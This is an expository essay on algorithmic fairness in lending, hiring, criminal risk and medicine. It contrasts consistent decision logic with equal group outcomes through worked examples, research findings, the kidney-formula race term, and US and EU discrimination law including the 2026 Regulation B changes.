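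The researchers applied this test to models that used American census data to predict people's income, employment and commuting time, and whether they had recently moved. For income, the inspector's AUC ranged from 0.60 for distinguishing Black from mixed-race people to 0.80 for distinguishing Asian people from those in the category "other". When the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the AUC was 0.50.

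Mougan and colleagues compared nine pairs of racial groups on each of the four tasks, making 36 comparisons. The inspector's AUC was above 0.55 in all of them. In 16, a classifier given only the model's predictions had an AUC below 0.55, which they treat as no violation of demographic parity. For commuting times of Asian and Black people, for example, the AUC was 0.68 with attributions and 0.50 with predictions. Some difference in this direction is unsurprising, because the attributions add up to the score and so contain at least as much information.

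A low AUC can also mean that the inspector is too simple. For one model, the AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 depending on the kind of inspector. The researchers mostly used logistic regression, which could not tell women from men among the applicants to Ana and Ben's lender. Within each group, every list of attributions is as common as the same list with its signs reversed. No weighted sum of attributions therefore tends to be higher for women than for men, so the AUC is 0.5. A decision tree could identify every woman by checking whether an applicant's income attribution is more than 10 points above or below zero.

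The inspector also leaves out the attribution of the protected attribute. So model B passes if income and years in work have the same distribution in both groups, even though its bonus raises the scores of group 1. The proof that Equal Treatment implies parity applies only when the list of attributions is complete.

### A group-blind model that fails

Model A, which weights income and years equally and ignores the group, can violate Equal Treatment too. Suppose that the two groups are equally large and that everyone has 6 for years and either 3 or 6 for income. One-third of group 0 and two-thirds of group 1 have the higher income. The average income is 4.5, so the attribution of income is 0.5 × (6 − 4.5) = 0.75 for people with the higher income and −0.75 for the others.

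Model A scores people with the higher income 6 and everyone else 4.5, so with a threshold of 5.5 it approves only those with the higher income. The approval rates are 33% in group 0 and 67% in group 1. The distributions of attributions also differ between the groups, so Equal Treatment fails. Yet any two people with the same figures have identical attributions and get the same decision.

An inspector for this model would have an AUC of 0.67, about the same as Mougan and colleagues found for the predicted incomes of Asian and Black people. A model that never received race could therefore produce such a result just because the groups differ in some relevant feature. In the census data, education was often among the features that contributed most. Ferrara, a co-author of the paper, writes that an inspector that performs better than chance proves that the model treats groups differently. For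 model A, this is true only if treating groups differently includes applying one rule to groups with different incomes.

The researchers' own examples have the same problem. They recommend Equal Treatment for the blind review of scientific papers, where an author's country should not influence the reviewers. But if papers from one country are better on average, a perfectly blind reviewer will violate the criterion. Mougan Navarro (2025) develops the idea further in the thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, and describes equal treatment in college admissions as judging every application by the same criteria. A college that did this would fail the test if one group had better grades.

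The difference between the two kinds of consistency is visible in a formula:

P(φ | A = a) = Σₓ P(φ | X = x, A = a) × P(X = x | A = a).

The first term after the summation sign describes how the model treats people with features x who belong to group a. Consistent logic requires this term to be the same for every group. The last term is the share of group a that has those features, which depends on the population and not on the model. Equal Treatment requires the totals on the left to be equal across groups, so a difference between groups in either term can violate it.

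A model can also satisfy Equal Treatment while evaluating the two members of every matched pair differently, as the lender with city and country formulas does. Equal Treatment is therefore not a stricter version of consistent logic.

Equal attributions therefore guarantee equal approval rates if the comparison does not condition on similarity. If it does, the same proof applies only among people with the same relevant features and establishes conditional demographic parity, which means equal approval rates for women and men who have, say, the same income and years in work. Overall rates can still differ to the extent that the groups' features differ. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, consistent logic also implies Equal Treatment and demographic parity.

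Doing without a similarity measure does help when a model relies on a proxy such as browsing history. A similarity measure that includes the proxy can hide its effect, but an inspector would detect that the proxy's attributions differ between groups. Mougan Navarro lists five requirements for a measure of equal treatment: it should detect proxies, detect discrimination against groups, explain what it finds, and need neither the true outcomes nor a causal model. Equal Treatment meets these requirements, but it also flags income and education whenever groups differ in them, whether or not they are legitimate grounds for the decision.

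### Uneven data and inconsistent models

If a consistent model can have unequal outcomes, a gap between groups may come from the data as well as from the model's logic. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how much each contributes, using the networks they had trained with a penalty for inconsistent local weights. The penalty reduced the average gap in positive prediction rates across the seven datasets from 19 to 12 percentage points. It narrowed the gap on every dataset except COMPAS.

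On COMPAS, the score on the consistency test rose from 0.619 to 0.982, while the gap between African-American and other defendants grew from 23.9 to 26.1 points. The ordinary network had already passed the test, so there was little inconsistency to remove. Features such as prior offences, which are correlated with race in these data, still had an effect.

Even the smaller gap was well above the 13.2-point difference between the groups' recorded rates of reoffending. A threshold can widen a difference between groups. If everyone in one group had a 55% chance of reoffending and everyone in the other had a 45% chance, a 50% threshold would turn a 10-point difference in risk into a 100-point difference in predictions.

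To separate the two influences, the researchers combined data with and without a difference between groups with consistent and inconsistent networks. They produced the inconsistent networks by reversing the penalty, so that training rewarded different local weights within matched pairs. The table gives the gap in positive predictions, in percentage points, for four of the datasets:

| Data | Even data, consistent network | Uneven data, consistent network | Even data, inconsistent network | Uneven data, inconsistent network |
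|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 5.3 | 26.1 | 32.8 | 28.4 |
| Adult | 1.8 | 5.5 | 37.5 | 17.8 |
| Law school | 0.2 | 0.4 | 43.8 | 25.5 |
| Synthetic | 1.2 | 22.2 | 12.4 | 34.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a network with consistent logic has equal outcomes between groups if it is trained on unbiased data. They also conclude that biased data and inconsistent logic can each cause a gap in outcomes, and that inconsistent logic has the stronger effect.

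Wang and colleagues made the real datasets even by using the method of Zemel and colleagues to remove information about the group from the features. This largely determines the first conclusion in advance, because it leaves a network almost no information it could use to produce a gap. They acknowledge that such a network cannot favour either group. When they reversed the penalty on these data, the networks remained consistent.

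The researchers had to give the networks group information again to make them inconsistent. In one version they restored the true protected attribute. In the other, which the table shows for the real datasets, they assigned people to two fictitious groups by a virtual coin toss and rewarded the network for relying on the result. The resulting gaps of 33 to 44 points show that a network can use a group label to separate people. The size of these gaps, and therefore how they compare with the effect of the data, depends on how strongly the researchers rewarded the network for using the label. On the original COMPAS data, making the network inconsistent added only 2.3 points to a gap of 26.1.

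The law-school figure of 0.4 should also be read with caution. About 89% of the students in these data passed the bar exam, so a network that predicts a pass for nearly everyone is quite accurate and has almost no gap between groups, however uneven the data are.

The synthetic data are more informative because Wang and colleagues knew how they had generated them. In the uneven version, 65% of one group and 35% of the other have a positive label, and the two main features depend only on the label. The consistent network was right in 87.2% of cases. As positive and negative labels are equally common, its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate must be 2 × 0.872 − 1 = 0.744. If these rates are the same in both groups, the gap in positive predictions should be

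(true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × difference in positive labels = 0.744 × 0.30 = 0.223.

The measured gap was 0.222, so the difference in labels can account for all of it without any difference in the network's logic. The gap alone does not show whether the data are "biased", as Wang and colleagues call them. It would be the same whether the labels were accurate and the groups really differed in the predicted outcome, or a prejudiced official had assigned the labels and a consistent network had reproduced that prejudice.

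### Training for equal outcomes

Wang and colleagues also trained networks for demographic parity, using three existing methods. All three reduced the gaps between groups considerably, but the networks were inconsistent on all seven datasets, including COMPAS and the law-school data, the only two on which ordinary training had produced consistent networks.

The SHAP values of the protected attribute suggest that this happened because the networks trained for parity learned to offset differences in the data, much as model B could use its bonus to compensate group 1 for a lower average income. The values favoured the advantaged group or neither group after ordinary training, but favoured the disadvantaged group after training for parity. On COMPAS, the signs were reversed because a positive prediction means that someone will reoffend, but the effect was the same.

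Wang and colleagues show the offset more directly in an extension of their earlier experiment with logistic regression. They again set the weight of the protected attribute by hand, but this time it could favour either group. With a weight of zero, the model was consistent but there was a gap in outcomes between the groups. As the weight favouring the disadvantaged group grew, the gap narrowed and then opened in the opposite direction. The model was no longer consistent at the weight that made outcomes equal.

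The researchers prefer to avoid this offset by cleaning the data first and then training a consistent model on them. But the cleaning can itself apply different rules to different groups, as when the college added points to SAT results before its model received them. The method of Zemel and colleagues can weight features differently in each group, so the model may receive different features for two applicants who have identical files but belong to different groups. The complete procedure from file to decision can therefore be inconsistent even when the model is consistent.

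*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* reports how strongly the two kinds of fairness were correlated across 140 trained models, from seven training methods, four datasets and five divisions of each dataset. The study compared each model's gap in error rates between the two groups with its GCIG score, which measures how much people's attributions change between the groups' baselines. The correlation was 0.24, so the gap in error rates explained only about 6% of the variation in GCIG. Within individual datasets, the correlation was 0.38 on German Credit, 0.26 on Bank Marketing, −0.02 on Adult and −0.12 on COMPAS.

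The researchers infer that equalized odds does not guarantee consistent explanations. The example of Ana and Ben's lender already proves this, and the study adds little evidence of how often models meet one criterion but not the other. On COMPAS, five methods had identical gaps, which left little variation for GCIG to correlate with. Because GCIG can be high for a model that ignores the group, some of the unexplained variation may also be unrelated to unequal treatment.

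### Pursuing both goals at once

Germino and colleagues accept that neither goal ensures the other and train for both. They measure consistency with their explanation difference:

explanation difference = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ |φⱼ(xᵢ, A = 0) − φⱼ(xᵢ, A = 1)|,

where N is the number of people and φⱼ(xᵢ, A = a) is the attribution of feature j for person i with the group set to a. Model B scores 1, since the attribution of the group changes from −0.5 to +0.5 for everybody. Model A scores 0, even when its approval rates are 33% and 67%.

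Their training therefore minimises the sum of three losses, which penalise a low F1 score, the gap in positive predictions and the explanation difference. A second network, FastSHAP, learns to estimate the Shapley values during training. The researchers check the finished model with a separately trained copy of FastSHAP.

Germino and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets. In one comparison, they ranked eight networks trained with different combinations of the losses. The table gives the average ranks of five of them, where 1 is best:

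| Trained for | F1 | Gap in positive predictions | Explanation difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 only | 2.1 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| F1 and equal outcomes | 2.5 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| F1 and equal explanations | 3.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| All three | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Equal outcomes and equal explanations | 6.7 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Adding either fairness loss to F1 improved the ranks on both fairness measures, so the two goals overlap somewhat. The network trained without regard to accuracy did best on both measures, as would a model that refused everyone.

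The method also outperformed five existing fairness methods overall. Germino and colleagues combined the three measures using every possible set of weights, and their network had the best total for 59% of the weightings, compared with 17% for the next best method. This comparison favours their network because the other methods were not trained to reduce the explanation difference, which on average counts for a third of the total.

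Two networks trained on the law-school data predicted passes for women and men at rates that differed by less than 0.3 percentage points. But the explanation difference was 0.03 for the researchers' network and 0.43 for one trained with an adversary. The second network lowered men's scores for being men, which offset their advantage on other features. The researchers chose these two networks from a single run as the best and the worst, so the contrast is not typical. A small gap in predicted pass rates is also easy to achieve when nearly everyone passes.

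In the example with two income levels, a lender using Model A could meet both goals completely only by ignoring income. Adding a bonus for group 0 would equalize approval rates but create an explanation difference. Without income, the lender would have to approve or refuse all applicants, since everyone has worked for the same number of years. With more features, a lender could rely more on those that are similar in both groups, but it would usually lose some accuracy.

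### Equal predictive values as procedural fairness

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, also separates fair procedures from fair results, but does not compare reasons. Hinsch considers a model procedurally fair if its predictions are equally reliable for every demographic group. For loans, this means that the share of approved applicants who repay must be the same in each group, and so must the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. These shares are the model's predictive values.

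Statistical models use any feature that correlates with the outcome, whether or not it is a cause. Hinsch argues that a loan applicant therefore cannot demand that a lender consider only causes of repayment, but can demand not to face a greater risk of misjudgement than members of other groups.

Equalized odds also compares such risks, but Hinsch rejects it because its rates are conditional on whether applicants would repay, which is what the lender is trying to find out. The true-positive rate, for instance, is the chance of approval for someone who would repay. If 60% of the women and 40% of the men would repay, and the lender's error rates are the same as in the original example, 75% of approved women repay, compared with 57% of approved men, so approval predicts repayment less reliably for men. Hinsch concludes that error rates should differ when repayment rates do, and that the two criteria,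 which are well known to conflict, are not equally good definitions of fairness.

One objection is that people may know more about themselves than the model does. An airline passenger who knows he is carrying no bomb can treat the false-positive rate as his own risk of a false alarm. Hinsch replies that security staff do not know what the passenger knows and cannot be obliged to act on it. In lending, applicants are often as uncertain about their future as the bank is.

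Ana and Ben's lender decides inconsistently even though its predictive values are equal for women and men. In each group, 150 of the 200 approved applicants repay and 110 of the 200 refused applicants would have defaulted, so the predictive values are 75% and 55% for both. Yet the lender refuses 100 women with low salaries and long careers and approves 100 men with the same salaries and career lengths, who repay no more often. Hinsch writes that a model with equal predictive values treats no group worse merely because of an arbitrary trait. This is true here of women and men as a whole, but the lender still treats these 100 women worse merely because they are women.

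Hinsch could answer that people with the same predictive features should be treated equally, a principle the article accepts. Sex does not predict repayment in this example, so the lender violates that principle. But the principle is a requirement of consistency, and a lender can violate it without making its predictive values unequal.

A consistent lender can also have unequal predictive values. Suppose that it approves everyone with a salary of $50,000 and refuses everyone with $30,000, and that applicants of each kind repay as often as before. There are still 100 women of each kind and 100 men of each kind with the higher salary, but only 50 of the 200 men with the lower salary have long careers. Among the refused applicants, 45% of the women would have repaid, compared with 37.5% of the men. The lender is therefore more likely to be wrong when it refuses a woman than when it refuses a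 man, although it treats her exactly as it would treat a man with her salary and career.

The difference disappears if the lender reports an accurate probability of repayment for each kind of applicant instead of a yes or no. A score of 60% then means a 60% chance of repayment for both women and men. Whether a consistent lender is judged fair can therefore depend on whether one examines its scores or its decisions.

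Hinsch accepts that a fair procedure can have unacceptable results. A refusal may impose a burden out of proportion to its benefits, for example when a poor applicant gets a low credit rating for moving house often. Fair decisions can also add up to an unjust distribution, such as too few women in senior management. Hinsch treats these as questions of distributive justice rather than procedural fairness, and denies that a procedure can be unfair to a group if it is fair to every member. Someone who accepts this distinction can regard the gap on COMPAS as a possible injustice without concluding that the consistent network's decision logic is unfair.

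The two views of procedure differ most clearly over using the protected attribute. Hinsch sees no general reason to exclude sex from a model if it improves the predictions, and points out that women cause fewer traffic accidents on average than men but pay the same for insurance where insurers must ignore sex. If an insurer gave women a discount, an auditor who matched drivers on everything except sex would find that the attributions differed in every pair.

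## When different rules for different groups may be fairer

The main argument against requiring consistent decision logic is that when a fact means different things in two groups, a single rule is likely to misjudge at least one of them. For example, a woman can be a lower risk than a man with the same driving record.

*Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, contrasts a narrow view of equality of opportunity with a middle view. The narrow view amounts to individual fairness. On the middle view, decision-makers should also treat some seemingly different people alike, because their differences come from injustice or misfortune that ought not to count.

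### A test score with two meanings

Suppose an employer tests 800 native-born applicants and 400 immigrants. The immigrants take the test in a second language and lose 10 points as a result.

| Test score | Native-born: applicants, of whom would do the job well | Immigrants: applicants, of whom would do the job well |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | none | 100, 20 |
| 50 | 200, 40 | 100, 40 |
| 60 | 200, 80 | 100, 60 |
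| 70 | 200, 120 | 100, 80 |
| 80 | 200, 160 | none |

The employer wants to hire everyone who is more likely than not to do the job well. That means a cut-off of 70 for native-born applicants and 60 for immigrants. A mistake is hiring someone who would do badly or rejecting someone who would do well:

| Rule | Mistakes about native-born applicants | Mistakes about immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 for everyone | 240 (30%) | 140 (35%) |
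| 60 for everyone | 280 (35%) | 120 (30%) |
| 70 for native-born, 60 for immigrants | 240 (30%) | 120 (30%) |

If the employer has to use one cut-off, 70 gives the fewest mistakes overall, because native-born applicants are the larger group. But the employer then hires only 40% of the immigrants who would do well, compared with 70% of the native-born applicants who would. With two cut-offs, the employer hires 70% of the applicants who would do well in each group, and the rule also satisfies equalized odds.

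The drawback is that an immigrant with 60 points gets the job and a native-born applicant with 60 does not. The two cut-offs work like a 10-point bonus for immigrants, so the employer's rule resembles model B, and comparing complete attributions would flag it.

A defender of consistency can reply that the two applicants with 60 points are not similar, since one has a 60% chance of doing well and the other 40%. The employer does treat applicants with similar chances alike. The reply succeeds, but it makes consistency harder to audit. An auditor of Ana and Ben's lender only had to know which features were relevant to a loan, while the employer's auditor also has to know how the test relates to performance in each group.

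The employer could also ask applicants whether they took the test in a second language and add 10 points for everyone who did, so that a single rule can serve both groups. A bonus for all immigrants overrates those who grew up speaking the language of the test, and it leaves out native-born applicants who grew up speaking another language. *Relative notions of fairness* describes a similar objection to broad generalisations: a fire service should give every applicant a fitness test instead of assuming that women are weaker. A single rule only works this way when someone knows why a feature means different things for different groups and can measure the cause.

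### Separate cut-offs

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* showed in 2016 how to derive group-specific cut-offs from any trained score. The method uses only each person's score and group. Raising a group's cut-off lowers both its true-positive and false-positive rates, so each group has a curve of possible pairs of rates. Picking one point on each curve is enough to equalize the true-positive rates alone, a criterion the paper calls equal opportunity.

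Equalized odds requires the same true positive and false positive rates in both groups, but the groups' ROC curves may not meet at a useful point. The method then makes some decisions at random. For the group whose score is more accurate, the lender might randomly approve some people between two cut-offs, which makes its decisions less accurate until the rates match the other group's. The paper defends this because the lender then bears the cost of a score that works badly for one group, and so has an incentive to improve the score.

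Ten years later, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* did the same for equal predictive values, the criterion that Hinsch prefers. On American credit scores, the most accurate rule was right in 88.2% of cases. Among the people it approved, 91% of white and 79% of Black borrowers repaid; among those it refused, 20% of white and 13% of Black people would have repaid. The adjusted rule brought these figures to 91% and 23% for both groups and lowered accuracy to 86.8%.

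Both changes for Black applicants suggest a stricter cut-off, so some of them probably missed out on a loan because of equal reliability. No cut-off could produce the required figures for white applicants. The rule therefore has to give some of them a chance of credit while refusing others with higher scores, which makes it inconsistent even within one group.

### Separate models

Using a different cut-off for each group cannot help if a feature has opposite meanings in the two groups. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, give an extreme example, in which a high value of one feature always means success in the majority and failure in the minority. A single linear formula can give one group a bonus, but it has to apply the same weight to the feature in both groups, so it cannot be right more than half the time in both.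 They prove that, in the worst case, using one linear rule instead of a separate one for each group adds at least 25 percentage points to the error rate, even when group membership is one of the features.

The proposed solution is to decouple the groups by training a separate model for each. For every group, the method finds the most accurate model that approves one person, two people and so on. It then picks the combination with the lowest joint loss, a formula that sets out how much the designer cares about accuracy and about differences between groups. One possible formula is

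joint loss = (1 − λ) × (e₁ + e₂) + λ × |e₁ − e₂|,

where e₁ and e₂ are the groups' error rates and λ is the weight on equality. If λ is more than ½, the formula can reward pointless harm. With λ = 0.75 and error rates of 40% and 20%, the loss is 0.30. Raising the second group's error rate to 40% lowers the loss to 0.20, although nobody is better off. The paper compares this to a teacher who closes a gap in a class by deliberately misteaching the stronger pupils.

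Separate training also leaves less data for each model. The method can therefore add examples from the other group at a reduced weight, chosen by testing. In experiments on 47 datasets, decoupling improved predictions more often than it worsened them, but without the added examples a single model often did better. The researchers had no real protected attributes, so they split each dataset by its first suitable yes-or-no feature. The results therefore show that the technique can work, but not how often groups such as women and men need different models.

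### Would each group choose its own rule?

Model C and the model used by Ana and Ben's lender are also decoupled, so we need a way to tell useful differences from arbitrary ones. In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) propose two conditions. Rationality requires each group's model to be at least as accurate for that group as a pooled model that ignores group membership. Envy-freeness requires it to be at least as accurate for that group as any other group's model.

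The employer's two cut-offs meet both conditions. The error rate for immigrants is 30% under their own cut-off and 35% under the shared one, and native-born applicants lose nothing. Ana and Ben's lender meets only one of them. Each of its two formulas misjudges 35% of applicants in either group, so neither group has a reason to envy the other. But a pooled rule that ignored sex and refused only people with both a low salary and a short career would misjudge 30%, so women and men would both do better under it.

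Ustun and colleagues show that a pooled model can favor one group arbitrarily. In their example, two groups of 604 and 600 people have opposite patterns. Because the first group has four more people, a pooled model follows its pattern, misjudging 33% of its members and 67% of the other group. Requiring the pooled model to be equally accurate for both groups results in a 50% error rate for each, while separate models have a 33% error rate for each.

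The researchers also tested a method that separates people into groups only where this helps. It starts with a pooled model, tries divisions by attributes such as age and sex, and discards any division that fails a test on held-out data. On five datasets covering income, rearrest, violent crime, sleep apnoea and lung cancer, the final models showed no significant violation of either condition. Logistic regressions trained separately for each group produced five violations across three of the datasets. However, the method assumes that a division is harmless unless the data show otherwise, so a small group could be worse off without anyone detecting it.

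Ustun and colleagues intend these conditions mainly for medicine, where patients generally want an accurate diagnosis. They consider equal treatment more suitable for hiring and sentencing. Loan applicants are more like job applicants than patients, since someone who expects to default may prefer a lender who makes mistakes. The conditions also concern group averages, so an individual can do worse under a rule that suits most of the group.

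A lender may not know which group an applicant belongs to. For such cases, *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) pursues the same goal without using sensitive attributes, and tries to avoid harming any group.

### Hidden rules based on hair length

Many organisations want equal results but cannot use the protected attribute openly, so a common approach is to use it during training and withhold it from the finished model. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) call these methods disparate learning processes and argue that they replace an explicit group rule with a hidden one.

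They demonstrated this with 2,000 invented job applicants. Employers had hired based only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to hiring but tended to be longer among women. The researchers applied an existing method for equalizing results without giving the model the applicants' sex.

The trained model hired women and men at nearly the same rate by favoring applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom employers would previously have hired, and it hired some long-haired men with much less experience.

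This model applies one formula to everyone, so it passes the test of consistent logic as long as the similarity measure includes hair length. An employer that openly set separate experience cut-offs for men and women would fail the test, but would at least hire the most experienced women first.

The researchers found the same pattern in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted women and men at almost equal rates, so they created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. They then trained a model to equalize the results. It reversed 43 admissions, including those of five women whose other features, such as country and interests, were more typical of men.

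Separate cut-offs narrowed the gap in admission rates slightly more than the hidden method did at the same accuracy. They brought women's admission rate to 78.3% of men's, compared with 77.6% for the hidden method and 71.4% for ordinary training. They could make the rates practically equal with a further loss of less than one percentage point in accuracy. The two methods differed more on the Adult income data, where the corresponding figures were 53% for separate cut-offs and 29% for the hidden method.

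Lipton and colleagues also prove that, at the same approval rates, no rule that ignores group membership can be more accurate than the best group-specific cut-offs. The proof assumes that each person's true probability of success is known, but this is harder to estimate for small groups. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the criticism from accuracy to incentives and warns that such methods may amplify the injustices they are meant to correct.

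### The race term in kidney-function estimates

Medicine provides a real case of a group-specific rule and its removal. Doctors estimate how much blood the kidneys filter from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail. In 2009 a research consortium, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, published a formula that became widely used. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it was

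estimate = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black.

The multiplier of 1.159 came from studies in which Black participants had better kidney function, on average, than others with the same creatinine level. Greater muscle mass was a common explanation, but the evidence for it was weak.

If two men are 50 and have a creatinine level of 3.6, the formula gives 21.5 for the one who is Black and 18.6 for the other. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower, so only the second man could do so. In 2021 the consortium published a new formula without race, which gives both men 19.7.

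The consortium compared the formulas with direct measurements of kidney function in 4,050 people. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size:

| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

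Simply deleting the race term would have doubled the size of the error for Black patients. The new formula instead splits the error between the groups. It is no more accurate for Black patients than the old one and less accurate for everyone else, so it looks worse by the standard of Ustun and colleagues.

The direction of an error matters as well as its size. An estimate of kidney function that is too high can delay a diagnosis or a transplant, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to reduce a dose or withhold a drug. The consortium calculated that the new formula would increase the share of Black adults diagnosed with chronic kidney disease, while the share among other adults would stay similar or fall.

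The American transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022 and, from January 2023, required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed. By March 2024, according to the Associated Press, more than 14,300 candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, two years on average.

A second blood test, for the protein cystatin C, offers a way to avoid the trade-off. Cystatin C levels depend less on muscle than creatinine levels do. In the consortium's tests, formulas that combined the two without a race term were more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups. The test measures something closer to the cause, as a question about language does in the employer's case.

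The new formula still treats women and men differently. A 50-year-old woman with a creatinine level of 3.6 gets an estimate of 14.8, about 5 points lower than a man of the same age and creatinine level. Few doctors object, because it is well established that men have more muscle on average. The 2021 change was therefore a judgement about one attribute and the evidence for using it, and did not commit medicine to using one rule for all groups.

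### Treatment and impact in law

American discrimination law separates disparate treatment from disparate impact. Lipton and colleagues summarise disparate treatment in employment as intentional discrimination, including decisions based openly on a protected attribute and the deliberate use of proxies, such as the literacy tests that once kept Black Americans from voting. Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice harms a protected group without adequate justification.

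Since 1991 the Civil Rights Act has specifically prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so the employer with two cut-offs would break the law. The Act makes no exception for tests whose scores mean different things in different groups. The hair-length model has no explicit group rule, but Lipton and colleagues argue that a model that reconstructs sex from other features should be at least as suspect as one that receives it directly.

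European Union law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, because of a protected attribute, than another person in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Unlike disparate treatment in American employment law, direct discrimination does not require intent.

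The clearest European ruling on group-specific formulas concerned insurance. A 2004 EU directive let member states allow different premiums for women and men if accurate statistics supported them. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down this exception, with effect from December 2012. The court said the principle of equal treatment requires that comparable situations not be treated differently, and that different situations not be treated in the same way, unless there is an objective justification.

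The EU's Council defended separate rules in legal terms by arguing that women and men might not be in comparable situations because they present different risks. The court answered that the directive was based on the premise that they were. It settled the dispute by choosing a measure of similarity based on the law's purpose instead of the statistics.

### American lending rules in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, sex, religion, national origin, marital status and age. Regulation B, which implements it, defines discrimination as treating an applicant less favourably than others. It also bars lenders from considering a prohibited ground when they evaluate creditworthiness, with some exceptions.

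Under American lending law, lenders may use separate models for different age groups, but not for different sexes or races. The official commentary on Regulation B, which bans discrimination in lending, describes scoring systems with one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else, each using the features that predict repayment in that age group. Lenders may use such a system if it is statistically sound and does not disadvantage people aged 62 or over.

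The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, changed other parts of it in 2026. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), was published on April 22 and took effect on July 21. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency now holds, for the first time in almost 50 years, that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

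Special purpose credit programmes let lenders offer credit on special terms to groups that have had trouble getting it. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* reports that the rule also prohibits or restricts such programmes if they select customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion. Both changes favour applying the same criteria to everyone, because they limit lenders' freedom to treat groups differently on purpose and reduce the legal risk when shared criteria produce unequal results.

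Courts may not accept the agency's reading of the Act, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers challenged the rule in a federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. Law360 counts this as the second suit against the rule. Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this law allows disparate-impact claims.

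Other federal agencies have done the same as the CFPB. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. The lenders say the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Lipton and colleagues described the technical side of this dilemma nine years earlier. A lender under pressure to equalize results without using race has an incentive to find a proxy like hair length.

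### Whether different reasoning is already unlawful

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* claims that a lender is not allowed to use different reasoning for men and women. It cites the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as a whole for this claim, without citing a particular provision or court decision.

The claim is right about Ana and Ben's lender. It uses sex to choose a formula, which Regulation B forbids, and it refuses 200 applicants while approving people of the other sex with the same figures. Equal approval rates would be a poor defence. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 employment case, that a fair "bottom line" for a group does not excuse discrimination against its members.

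Xiang and Raji's objection that an algorithm cannot have discriminatory intent is also weaker in lending than elsewhere. The official commentary on Regulation B has long stated that disparate treatment is illegal whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate. In this case, a person also chose to include the applicants' sex in the data given to the lender's model.

The paper goes further and describes different reasoning behind equal outcomes as disparate treatment in general, but that does not follow. Model A ignores the group, yet two nearly identical applicants can get the worst possible CEC score under it. A lender using model A has not considered sex, so the score is not evidence of a violation.

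The claim is also doubtful when a model has learned a proxy that nobody chose. If the model does not use sex explicitly and nobody intended to discriminate, an applicant would usually have to argue disparate impact, which the CFPB no longer recognises under the Act. Even under the old rule, that argument would have been difficult to make, because it starts from unequal results, and the paper defines hidden bias as a case in which the predictions agree.

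## Whether explanations show a model's real logic

When a model makes the same decision about two matched applicants, only an explanation can show that it used different logic for each. A regulator who wanted to act on this hidden bias would therefore have to trust feature attributions. But attributions come from a separate calculation, which can misrepresent the model.

### Models that seem to ignore the protected attribute

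Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, took trained neural networks and trained them a little further with a penalty for sensitivity to one protected attribute. They did this for ten combinations of dataset and attribute, such as race in COMPAS and sex in Adult, and explained the networks with six methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

Altering the networks almost eliminated the attribute from their explanations. In the Adult data, integrated gradients ranked sex among the five most important features for about 4,500 people before the change and about five after it. With SHAP, the number fell from about 3,800 to practically none. The altered networks were also 2 to 6 percentage points less accurate on new cases, and their predictions differed from the originals' for 7% to 19% of people, so the change affected some predictions as well as the explanations.

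Gaps in outcomes between groups widened for some attributes, narrowed for others and hardly changed for the rest. Dimanov and colleagues conclude that a low attribution for the protected attribute is little help in judging whether a model is fair.

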